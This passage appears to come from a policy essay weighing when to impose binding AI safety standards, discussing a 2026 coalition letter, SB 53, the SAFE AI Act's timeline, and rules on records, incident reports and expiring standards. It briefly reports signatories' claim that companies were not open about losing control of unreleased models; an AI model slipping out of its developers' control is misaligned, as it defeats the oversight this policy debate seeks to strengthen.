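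Advocates of immediate standards reply that companies will judge themselves in the meantime. In September 2026, a coalition asked Senate leaders for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories wrote that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether the companies kept their own commitments. Singer and colleagues take a middle position, since they want laws like SB 53 to produce evidence that later standards can draw on.

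The objection is convincing for pass marks on tests of what a model can do, but much less so for rules about records, access, incident reports and who must sign before a run resumes. A duty to log every alarm does not depend on any theory of how models work, and it would have been as useful in 2023 as it is now. Manheim and colleagues themselves favour audits of a company's process, and they object to standards that nobody has the job of revising. Early rules could therefore carry an expiry date, so that a poor one lapses unless somebody defends it. Companies would lobby to let good rules lapse too, which is a reason to give the decision to a body that has to publish its reasons.

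Legislators could also divide the 18 months that the SAFE AI Act allows. Developers could start keeping records and reporting incidents in the first month, while evaluators use the remaining months to pilot tests that nobody yet knows how to write.
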